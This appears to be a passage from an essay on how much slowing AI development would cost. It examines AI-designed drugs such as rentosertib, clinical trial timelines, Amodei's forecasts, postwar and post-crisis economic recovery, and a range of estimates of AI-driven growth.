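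COVID-19 vaccines were also unusually easy to design. Scientists knew which protein to target and how to stabilise it, and they had a method for turning a genetic sequence into a vaccine. For Alzheimer's disease or pancreatic cancer, researchers still disagree about what a drug should do, and they spend years on failed trials trying to find out. If AI could answer that question, it would save far more than two days, though each new drug would still need trials in patients.

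## Drugs designed with AI, from model to patient

Moderna already knew which protein its vaccine should target, but Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, used AI both to find a target and to design a molecule for it. The resulting drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), about 5 million people have IPF, and their median survival is three to four years. Two existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the scarring but don't stop it.

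### Eighteen months of design

A drug's target is the molecule in the body that it acts on, usually a protein. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's researchers chose one. They gave a program called PandaOmics data on gene activity in patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. Several algorithms each ranked the genes, and the program combined the rankings. To test the method, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it picked out proteins that drug companies later became interested in.

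For fibrosis, the researchers limited the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on and off) that were new as targets and that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Zuojun Xu, the doctor who leads the latest trial, says that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. Ren and colleagues make the narrower claim that nobody had studied it as a target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), although other researchers had connected it to several of the chemical pathways that drive scarring.

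A second program, Chemistry42, then proposed molecules that would fit a pocket in TNIK, using laboratory images of the protein's shape that other scientists had published. Chemists made and tested the most promising molecules. The early ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they hardly dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team revised them until it had rentosertib.

All this took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry average for reaching this point as two and a half to four years, which would mean that AI saved one to two and a half years. The company is the only source for the 18-month figure, so the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* recommends caution about it. But large drug companies now report similar savings. According to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking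 drug discovery*, Novartis used to take an average of three years to get from starting a project to having a candidate, and now takes 18 months to two years. Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing and testing a molecule, at eight weeks each. It now needs three rounds of four weeks, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12.

### Nine years of everything else

The dates below come mostly from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and a company release on Kyodo News PR Wire. The last row is Xu's estimate for a trial that goes well.

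| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | about 18 |
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | February to November 2021 | 9 |
| Tests in healthy people, including Phase 1 | November 2021 to April 2023 | 17 |
| Phase 2a, in patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Analysis, publication and planning | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
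| Phase 3 and approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 36 to 48 |

If the estimate holds, rentosertib will take ten to eleven years to go from idea to prescription, near the bottom of the 10 to 15 years that the American drug industry lobby PhRMA gives as normal. The work AI did takes up about a seventh of rentosertib's timeline. The gap between the last patient's visit in Phase 2a and the first dose in Phase 3 was longer than the whole design stage.

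Phase 1 tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people in New Zealand and 48 in China. In Phase 2a, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). This trial also mainly tested safety. In the three dose groups, 72 to 83 per cent of patients had at least one adverse event, against 71 per cent on placebo, and some stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

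The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml on average and the 17 on placebo lost 20.3 ml, a difference of about 119 ml in a disease where patients normally only get worse. But the groups were tiny. Combining the margins of error that Xu and colleagues give for each group puts the 95 per cent range for the difference at very roughly −10 to 250 ml, so chance could just about explain it.

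Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* describes other doubts from Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who wasn't involved. Patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone got no extra benefit from rentosertib, and Cruwys wanted to know why before anyone ran a larger trial. He also pointed out that Insilico had used the industry's standard data and animal models for IPF, which had produced no new treatment in 14 years. Most of the candidates failed in later trials, and rentosertib has yet to get through one.

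That trial began in September 2026 and will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks. The three to four years Xu gives for approval are about as long as a typical patient survives. So even if the drug works, and even though nobody has slowed AI down, perhaps half of the people diagnosed with IPF that autumn will die before it is on sale.

### Has anyone approved one?

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis. Takeda, which owns the drug, says the FDA has accepted its application and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. About 70 per cent of patients who took it in the main trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis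 trial* reports that more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill that acts on the same protein.

Whether zasocitinib would be the first AI drug depends on the definition, and there is no agreed one. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion upfront in 2022, used physics-based simulations as well as machine learning. Approval would do a lot for patients' quality of life, which would count in QALYs, but psoriasis rarely kills, so a delay in AI that held back the drug would cause almost no deaths.

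Other candidates have done worse. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed to get past an early trial. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not tested a drug on anyone, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

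### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, followed trial programmes from 2011 to 2020 and published average times and success rates in 2021. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues, a team led from the Boston Consulting Group, counted results for AI-discovered molecules in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

| Stage | Average time (BIO) | All drugs that pass (BIO) | AI-discovered drugs that pass (Jayatunga) |
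|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52% | 88% (21 of 24) |
| Phase 2: signs that it works | 3.6 years | 29% | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Phase 3: proof in many patients | 3.3 years | 58% | too few to count |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | none |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 8% | unknown |

BIO's times are longer than the trials themselves because they include the gaps between trials. If AI-discovered drugs kept the rates in the last column and then did as well as other drugs in Phase 3 and review, about 18 in 100 would reach patients instead of 8. That would be a big change in medicine, and 21 successes out of 24 in Phase 1 are hard to explain by luck alone.

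Four out of ten could easily be luck. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, and the ordinary rate of 29 per cent is well within that range. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45 per cent for companies built around AI, "based on limited clinical data". Phase 2 matters most here because it is where most drugs fail, usually because they don't help patients enough. Passing Phase 1 mainly shows that a molecule is tolerable and behaves as expected in the body, which chemistry software can help with even if nobody understands the disease any better.

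The number of AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing is growing slowly. Researchers counted 129 in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor on the team, told reporters he expected a sharp rise within three years. He didn't know whether the new drugs would succeed more often, and he didn't think they would be approved any faster, because human trials and regulators would still hold them up.

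### Why long trials don't make a delay cheaper

Even if AI speeds up only a small part of drug development, it doesn't follow that slowing AI would do patients little harm, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from remarks like Haque's.

Suppose an AI system that can work out what causes Alzheimer's disease comes into use in January 2030. A year later researchers have a good drug, and trials and approval take another eight years, so patients get it in January 2039. If a slowdown moves the system to January 2031, patients get the drug in January 2040. They wait a full year longer, even though AI contributes during only one of the nine years. As with the COVID-19 vaccines, testing that starts later finishes later, so pass-through is 100 per cent whether the trials take eight years or eight months.

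A long wait changes who misses out on the drug. They are the people who would have needed it in 2039, many of whom are healthy today. A long wait also gives ordinary research more time to find something just as good, in which case the delay would have done less harm.

A slowdown may not delay treatment if there are too few clinics to give the drug. Suppose the drug is an infusion that patients can have only where there are brain scanners and trained nurses, and a country won't have enough of either until January 2042. The drug would be ready three years before then without the slowdown and two years before with it. Patients would start treatment on the same day either way, so pass-through is zero.

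In general, treatment starts at the later of two dates, *A* + *W* and *C*, where *A* is when the AI arrives, *W* is the wait for design, trials and approval, and *C* is when the health system is ready. With *A* in January 2030 and *W* at nine years:

| Clinics ready (*C*) | Treatment starts without a slowdown | Treatment starts with a one-year slowdown | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2036 | January 2039 | January 2040 | 100% |
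| July 2039 | July 2039 | January 2040 | 50% |
| January 2042 | January 2042 | January 2042 | 0% |

This works only if *C* doesn't depend on AI. If the country starts building clinics when it sees that the drug works, or pays for them out of growth that AI brings, then slowing AI by a year also delays *C* by a year, and patients are treated a year later. So anyone who points to a shortage of clinics also has to argue that it would end on the same date whether or not AI is slowed.

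Hospitals can also run out of room for trials. Suppose they can start 50 new programmes a year, companies already have more candidates than that, and one in ten succeeds. Patients then get five new drugs a year. Now suppose AI adds a hundred candidates. If they are no better than the rest, hospitals still start 50 programmes and patients still get five drugs, so delaying AI makes no difference to them. If one in five of the AI candidates succeeds, companies will test those first and patients will get ten drugs a year. Delaying AI by a year then keeps patients at five for one more year.

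The value of AI in drug development depends on whether it makes candidates better or only more numerous, and the history of drug research suggests that more candidates are not enough. Scannell and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though chemists and geneticists had learned to make and screen molecules thousands of times faster. Scannell and Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Companies choose drugs by testing them on cells and animals, and a small improvement in how well those tests predict what happens in patients can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

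Cruwys complains that rentosertib went through the same animal models as the drugs that failed before it. If its target turns out to be right, that would be evidence that AI can choose targets better as well as faster, though one drug can't settle the question.

### If AI shortens the trials themselves

Sanofi says that, in developing an asthma drug called lunsekimig, it used AI to link early biological data to decisions about patients, which let it skip a dose-selection study and save at least a year.

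If AI halved the eight years of trials in the Alzheimer's example, patients would get the drug in January 2035, or in January 2036 if a slowdown delayed the AI by a year. Pass-through would still be 100 per cent. But the people who die waiting would be an earlier group of patients, who fall ill four years sooner, so more of them are alive today and more are already old.

Faster trials would also help drugs that no AI discovered. If a drug began an eight-year programme in January 2028, it would have six years left when an AI that doubles the speed of trials arrived in January 2030. It would then reach patients in January 2033 instead of 2036. If the AI arrived a year later, the drug would have five years left and reach patients in July 2033, a delay of six months. For an AI that multiplies the speed of trials by *s*, the drug is delayed by 1 − 1/*s* of the delay in AI, which is half at double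 speed and three-quarters at four times.

Regulators can save time without AI. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs it considered national priorities, promising a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Saving ten months would shorten BIO's ten-and-a-half-year path by about 8 per cent. BioSpace reported in November 2026 that the voucher programme might be winding down. In 2025 the FDA also began to phase out required animal tests for some kinds of drug, partly in favour of computer models. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have since introduced ten guiding principles for using AI in drug development. PYMNTS notes that the FDA has received more than 1,500 submissions involving AI.

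None of this has lowered the standard of proof very far. In November 2026 the FDA turned down a lung cancer drug, ivonescimab, because its Phase 3 trial hadn't shown that patients lived longer. Quicker review also doesn't reduce what patients lose from an AI slowdown, since a government that did both would leave them worse off than one that only sped up review. But the FDA can still get existing drugs to patients ten months sooner.

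### Amodei's forecast

The best-known case that AI could overcome these obstacles is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, nearly two years before he called for a slower pace. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works many times faster than a person, and runs as millions of copies. He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make as much progress as human researchers would have made in 50 to 100 years.

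Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output. Amodei asks the same about intelligence, and calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. When intelligence is plentiful, something else limits progress. He says this could be the speed at which cells and animals grow, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, or the laws of physics. He thinks clever enough researchers would get around many of these limits in time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from animals.

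He argues that intelligence is scarce in biology by pointing to the history of its great discoveries. He thinks a small number of them, perhaps one a year, drive most progress, and that scientists could often have made them much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. If a lack of insight caused that gap, more insight would have closed it. He estimates a speed-up of about ten times, rather than a hundred or more, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

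Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. He has a point, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients, such as 80 instead of 320. But smaller trials are more likely to miss rare side effects. If one person in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction, there is only an 8 per cent chance that at least one case will appear among 80 people given the drug. Patients with IPF might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but healthy people taking a pill against ageing probably shouldn't.

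Fitting 50 years of progress into ten is also difficult because researchers learn from one generation of drugs how to make the next. Companies can run hundreds of trials at once, but if each generation takes ten years, five fit into 50 years and only one fits into ten. For Amodei's forecast to come true, trials would have to be much shorter, or AI would have to predict what they would have taught researchers. Either may be possible, but many very good ideas for drugs would not be enough.

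The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make a general version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They show that when a process needs several steps, the steps that machines can't improve end up determining its speed. According to CNA, Aliza Apple, who runs a programme at Eli Lilly that shares AI models with smaller companies, thinks people who talk about curing all disease should start by curing one. Amodei granted in November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that trials and experiments would still take time. He spoke of his father, who died of a disease shortly before researchers found a cure, and hoped that "fewer families miss a cure by a few years".

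### Living to 150

Amodei also suggests that the same burst of progress could double the human lifespan to about 150. He calls this "on trend", since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century. But much of that increase came from a fall in child deaths, a gain that can't be repeated.

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky and colleagues looked at the countries where people live longest. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990, and that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100 unless somebody finds a way to slow ageing itself.

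A rough calculation shows why they needed the exception. From about the age of 30, a person's chance of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years. If doctors halved the chance of dying at every age, a man of 58 would face the risk that a man of 50 faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. Extending life from 80 years to 150 would take nearly nine halvings, which would cut the chance of dying at every age by a factor of about 430. Curing cancer and heart disease would cut it by far less, which is why Ashwin and colleagues got only 17.4 extra years from ending every ageing-related disease. But if a drug made the risk double every 16 years instead of every eight, people could live to about 150.

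Such a drug would be hard to test. Suppose 70-year-olds have a 2 per cent chance of dying in a year, and half of them take a drug that halves the speed of ageing. After one year the annual risk is about 2.2 per cent without the drug and 2.1 per cent with it, a difference too small to detect in a trial of normal size. After eight years it is 4 per cent without the drug and 2.8 per cent with it. Amodei's solution is a reliable blood test for ageing, so that researchers needn't wait for people to die. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six such tests, which estimate age from markers in the body. But no one knows whether patients whose scores improve on a drug go on to live longer, and researchers would have to wait to find out. That wait, too, starts only after the AI has done its work, so it doesn't reduce the harm of delaying AI.

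On Barnett's own estimate of the risk, a ten-year pause would do more harm than good if AI medicine added more than about seven years to the average life, and vastly more harm if it added centuries. A gain of seven years looks achievable. But nobody has yet slowed ageing in people, so a calculation that assumes a gain of centuries depends on AI finding out how.

### Results that don't have to wait

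Results in some sciences can be used without being tested on patients. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such a check could contain errors, but a mathematician could download a checked proof and use it the same day.

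Pass-through for a theorem is 100 per cent, as it was for the Alzheimer's drug, but a theorem reaches its users about nine years sooner. Delaying it also does far less harm. If the same 722 manuscripts had appeared in October 2027, mathematicians would have waited longer for the results, but nobody would have died because of the delay. In the fields where AI's results arrive fastest, delay mostly postpones benefits. The benefits that people lose by dying before they arrive are mostly in medicine, where results arrive slowest.

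### Which cures need the most capable models

The two leading drugs, rentosertib and zasocitinib, did not need a frontier model. PandaOmics and Chemistry42, which each do one kind of job, produced rentosertib before ChatGPT existed. A 2019 ban on training more capable general models would probably not have delayed either drug. Matt Truppo, who runs AI strategy for Sanofi's research, says models break down quickly without the right training data, and drug companies keep much of that data to themselves. For designing a molecule against a known target, a small model with good data may be the better tool.

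Finding out what goes wrong in Alzheimer's disease might take reading all the research, noticing a contradiction, designing an experiment, seeing it fail and trying something else. People hope general AI systems will do this kind of work. Barnett expects most cures to come from such systems, and Amodei describes his AI as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. Drug companies are moving towards general systems too. CNA reports that Novo Nordisk uses Anthropic's general models in its research, and that Anthropic has opened its own laboratory.

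A one-year pause in training the most capable models, which left existing ones in use, would affect medicine unevenly:

| Benefit | What it probably needs | What a one-year pause would probably cost |
|---|---|---|
| A better molecule for a known target | Narrow tools and good data | Little |
| Choosing doses, planning trials | Tools already in use, perhaps better ones later | Little at first |
| The cause of a disease nobody understands | Perhaps much more capable general systems | Up to a full year, years later |
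| Slowing ageing | The same, plus a way to test it | Up to a full year, if it is possible at all |
| Vaccines and basic care in poor countries | Money, staff and clinics | Close to nothing |

The third and fourth rows cover most of the deaths that Barnett and Andreessen want to prevent, but they have the least evidence. The drugs now in late trials can't show whether general models will find cures, because work on all of them began years before such models were any good. A target that a general model found in 2027 would, at rentosertib's pace, lead to a drug in about 2037 or 2038. Until then, people will have to judge general AI as a source of cures mostly by the results of Phase 2 trials, which are the first to test whether a drug's developers were right about the disease.

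## Economic recovery after wars and financial crises, and what it says about postponed growth

A drug that arrives a year late works just as well for everyone who falls ill afterwards, but an economy that misses one very good year might stay poorer permanently, because each year's growth builds on the last. Economists have studied whether economies make up the growth they lose to an interruption, mainly in bombed cities and in countries that went through financial crises, and the two kinds of case suggest different answers.

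### A boom that starts a year late

The growth rate is the percentage by which an economy's output rises in a year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Suppose that AI raises it to 10 per cent from January 2035, and that a slowdown moves the change to January 2036. With output at 100 at the start of 2035, and growth compounding continuously, the two paths look like this:

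| Start of year | Boom begins in 2035 | Boom begins in 2036 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 110.5 | 102.0 | 7.7% |
| 2045 | 271.8 | 250.9 | 7.7% |
| 2055 | 738.9 | 682.1 | 7.7% |

The delayed economy grew at 2 per cent in the year when the other grew at 10, so it is 7.7 per cent smaller (e^(−0.08) ≈ 0.923), and it stays that much smaller as long as both grow at the same rate. Economists call this a level loss, meaning that output stays below the path it would have followed even after growth resumes. But the delayed economy also reaches each level of income only about ten months after the other, whether in 2036 or 2055. The 7.7 per cent loss and the ten-month delay describe the same gap, and people tend to choose whichever suits their argument.

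The delayed economy catches up if the boom ends. Suppose a limit on land or energy stops growth when output reaches ten times its 2035 level. The economy without the delay gets there after 23.0 years and the delayed one after 23.8, and from then on they are equally rich. The delayed economy also catches up if the boom lasts twenty years and growth then returns to 2 per cent, because its boom ends a year later and it grows at 10 per cent during that extra year. As a rule of thumb, a one-year delay reduces output by about the difference between current growth and the old growth rate, so the shortfall is zero once growth is back at 2 per cent.

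People still permanently lose what they would have consumed in the meantime. In the twenty-year example, the yearly shortfalls add up to about five times the output of 2035.

Output can also return to its old path through catch-up, a spell of unusually fast growth. If chips and methods kept improving during the delay, so that growth resumed at 12 per cent instead of 10, the economy would return to that path in four years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports a well-known model in which the computing power needed to train a given AI system halves every 9 to 16 months. If that continued through a one-year pause, training the same system afterwards would take 40 to 60 per cent as much computing power. A pause might also stop some of the research behind those savings, which would make them smaller.

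Catch-up reduces the economic loss from a pause, but it is also the dangerous leap that Bostrom warned about. If AI makes up all the lost ground within a few months of a year-long pause, the economy loses very little. Safety researchers gain a year to work, but all the delayed progress then arrives in those few months.

### Bombed cities

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers destroyed large parts of Japan's cities. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), asked whether the hardest-hit cities stayed smaller. They compared the growth of 303 cities between 1940 and 1947 with their later growth. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the part of the 1940–47 change caused by the bombing.

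Davis and Weinstein found that by 1960 the typical city had regained the relative size it lost in the war. Some of the bombed cities had been growing fast before the war, though, and might have grown fast afterwards anyway. Once the earlier growth is taken into account, cities had regained about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

Government reconstruction spending explains little of the recovery. In the hardest-hit cities, including Tokyo and Hiroshima, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth of between 55 and 96 per cent. Returning residents explain more, because bombing killed on average about 1 per cent of the people in the cities with casualties and drove many more away. But Hiroshima also returned to its pre-war trend, though somewhat more slowly than the other cities, after the atomic bomb killed at least a fifth of its people.

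*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, a follow-up by the same economists, finds that bombed cities typically recovered their share of Japanese manufacturing and even the particular industries they had before. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* studies Hiroshima block by block and finds that the destroyed centre was the city's main hub again within five years. The location features the researchers measured couldn't explain this recovery. People may have rebuilt in the centre because they expected everyone else to.

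This evidence concerns where people lived and worked within Japan. Hiroshima could have regained its share of the population even if Japan as a whole had stayed poor. West Germany is a better example of recovery in output. Its economy grew by around 8 per cent a year in the 1950s, and output per person passed the pre-war level within about ten years of the surrender. The war had destroyed buildings and machines, but West Germany still had a large workforce with the skills to use new ones, and its firms could copy methods that American firms had developed in the meantime.

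### Financial crises

Economies seem to recover less well from financial crises than from wars. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, followed output in a large set of rich and poor countries after financial and political crises. They found a partial rebound after civil wars and no significant rebound after financial crises. After financial crises, growth went back to its old rate, but without the period of faster growth needed to return output to its old path. On average, output stayed about 5 per cent below that path after a balance-of-payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign currency), 10 per cent below after a banking crisis, and 15 per cent below when both struck together.

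Cerra and Saxena (2018) reported in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* that countries don't typically boom before crises and recessions. This was their answer to the objection that a crisis often ends a bubble, so the old growth path was never sustainable and the country hasn't really lost anything. With data up to 2012, they also extended their claim to all recessions, including those that follow small mistakes in economic policy. But their earlier paper had found that people were too optimistic about growth before financial crises, so some of the "lost" output may have existed only in forecasts.

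Recoveries also vary widely around the average. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 followed the standard pattern, regaining their old growth rates but not the output they had lost. Thailand grew more slowly for years after its 1997 crisis. Turkey eventually returned to its old output path after 2000, and Mexico rose above its old path after 1994. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* describes the lasting damage from the American recession of 2007 to 2009 as much smaller than its writer had feared, though still far from zero.

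An economy that loses physical assets but keeps its skills can recover completely in a decade or two, while one whose lenders and investors lose confidence often resumes growing from a lower level.

### Which of these a slowdown resembles

A pause in training AI models leaves chips, data centres and published methods in place, and most researchers alive and employable. In that respect it is much milder than a bombing, and one would expect a strong recovery. The danger is that investors leave and the pause works like a banking crisis, which is what Wolajacy's fear of an AI winter amounts to. Hiroshima's centre may have recovered because people expected it to, and investment in data centres could depend on expectations in the same way. Investors would have a reason to keep building if the pause had a fixed end and clear conditions for restarting. Without these they might not, and the pause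 might also never end.

Neither comparison fits exactly, because wars and crises disrupt growth that was already under way, whereas a slowdown in AI holds back faster growth that no economy has yet experienced. A banking crisis that costs 10 per cent of output puts people out of work and leaves them with debts. A delayed boom that leaves output 7.7 per cent lower than it would have been makes nobody poorer than before, except people who had borrowed or invested in the expectation of it.

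West Germany could also grow quickly because the United States was ahead and could be copied. If one country paused AI development, its companies could likewise copy foreign rivals. A worldwide pause would leave nobody to copy, so catch-up would have to come from chips, data and ideas that had accumulated unused.

### How much growth there is to delay

The cost of a year's delay depends far more on how much growth AI would bring than on whether postponed growth is later recovered, and estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred.

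The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, which Cunningham summarises, is at the low end. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy, that automating 23 per cent of those will be profitable within ten years, and that doing so cuts their labour costs by 27 per cent. Since only 4.6 per cent of tasks change, and labour is only part of their cost, productivity rises by about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The economists Aghion and Bunel used the same method with different inputs and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group, estimates 0.15 points, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI.

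These are mostly estimates of what AI tools like those of 2023 and 2024 would do once firms adopted them. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected comes from a study of GPT-4. AI systems can now do much longer and harder work, so his figure is a poor guide to the economic harm of delaying the next generation.

Economists don't expect explosive growth even when they consider much more capable AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, along with AI experts and others, to forecast American growth. The median economist expected 2.5 per cent a year. If AI progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI systems outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, the forecast for 2050 rises to 3.5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for that case. AI experts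 forecast 5.3 per cent for the same case, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it was coming, so better AI models alone may not settle the argument.

At the high end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which machines can do every task within twenty years, and growth reaches 18 per cent. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI whose authors include Matthew Barnett, world output grows by 30 per cent a year by 2035 under the default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect 30 per cent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

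### Tasks that resist automation

Most of the gap between these numbers comes from different assumptions about what happens when AI can do nearly all tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats output as a chain of essential tasks, so the tasks that machines can't improve limit how fast the whole economy grows, as they do in drug development.

If AI makes a set of tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Jones and Tonetti put σ at 0.3, which means substitution is difficult. Unlimited free software, about 2 per cent of the American economy, would then raise output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited free mental work of every kind, about a third of the economy, would raise it by roughly 19 per cent.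 That is a large gain, but spread over twenty years it adds less than one percentage point to annual growth. The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.75, unlimited free mental work would more than triple output.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, and the ideas make more automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income approaches infinity before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. This is the same ceiling as in the earlier example, and an economy that started late would eventually reach it too.

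The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks this is far too slow and expects at least 30 per cent growth by 2040, because he expects automation to happen earlier. Other recent work is split on the same question:

- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical tasks as the lasting obstacle, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) thinks it will be the cost of having people check what AI has done.
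- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the idea to AI research itself. If AI gets better at the research tasks it can do but takes over the remaining ones too slowly, the human share of the work comes to govern the pace, and growth slows.
- *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that such tasks needn't prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough. It puts current systems below the threshold but probably approaching it.

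The high estimates depend on models in a way that the low ones don't, because nobody has observed an economy in which machines do most of the research. But the low estimates depend on the assumption that AI will resemble earlier technologies, and no machine during the 150 years of 2 per cent growth could do most mental work.

The rule of thumb from the first example turns each estimate into the cost of a delay. The table assumes that growth would be 2 per cent without AI, and that delaying AI by a year delays its effect on growth by a full year.

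| Estimate | Growth with AI | Shortfall from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 0.07% |
| Penn Wharton | 2.15% | 0.15% |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern (2075) | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| OECD, most exposed countries | 2.4 to 3.3% | 0.4 to 1.3% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress (2050) | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress (2050) | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace (2040) | 9.6% | 7.3% |
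| Korinek and Suh | 18% | 15% |
| *GATE* | 30% | 24% |

The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that 3.5 per cent growth would make the American economy worth $54.7 trillion in 2050. A one-year delay would make it about $800 billion smaller that year.

The assumption of full pass-through is most doubtful in the upper rows, where a shortage of electricians or power stations may hold growth back no matter when AI arrives. Pass-through is likely to be higher in the lower rows, since firms expecting 30 per cent growth would build as fast as they could, leaving AI itself as the constraint. The harm from delay is therefore even more concentrated in the lower rows than the table suggests.

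Growth of 18 or 30 per cent would require AI to do nearly all work, including AI research, and those are also the conditions in which people most fear losing control of it. Yudkowsky expects no such boom. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as predicting that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". None of the figures in the table accounts for that possibility, and Jones weighs growth against the risk of extinction in a separate model.

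### People who don't see the recovery

Newcomers and later births restored Hiroshima's place among Japanese cities, but the people who had died there had no part in its recovery. Not all survivors elsewhere recovered. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that slightly worse social and economic outcomes persisted for decades in the parts of Tokyo hit by the firebombing, although the city as a whole grew rich.

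In the example of the twenty-year boom, suppose a woman of 70 has ten years to live and a man of 20 has fifty, and both have average incomes that rise with output. The one-year delay takes more money from him, about five years' worth of 2035 income compared with 1.3 for her. But he lives for three decades after the economy has caught up, so he loses 1.4 per cent of his income over the fifty years. She dies before it catches up and loses 7.5 per cent of her remaining income.

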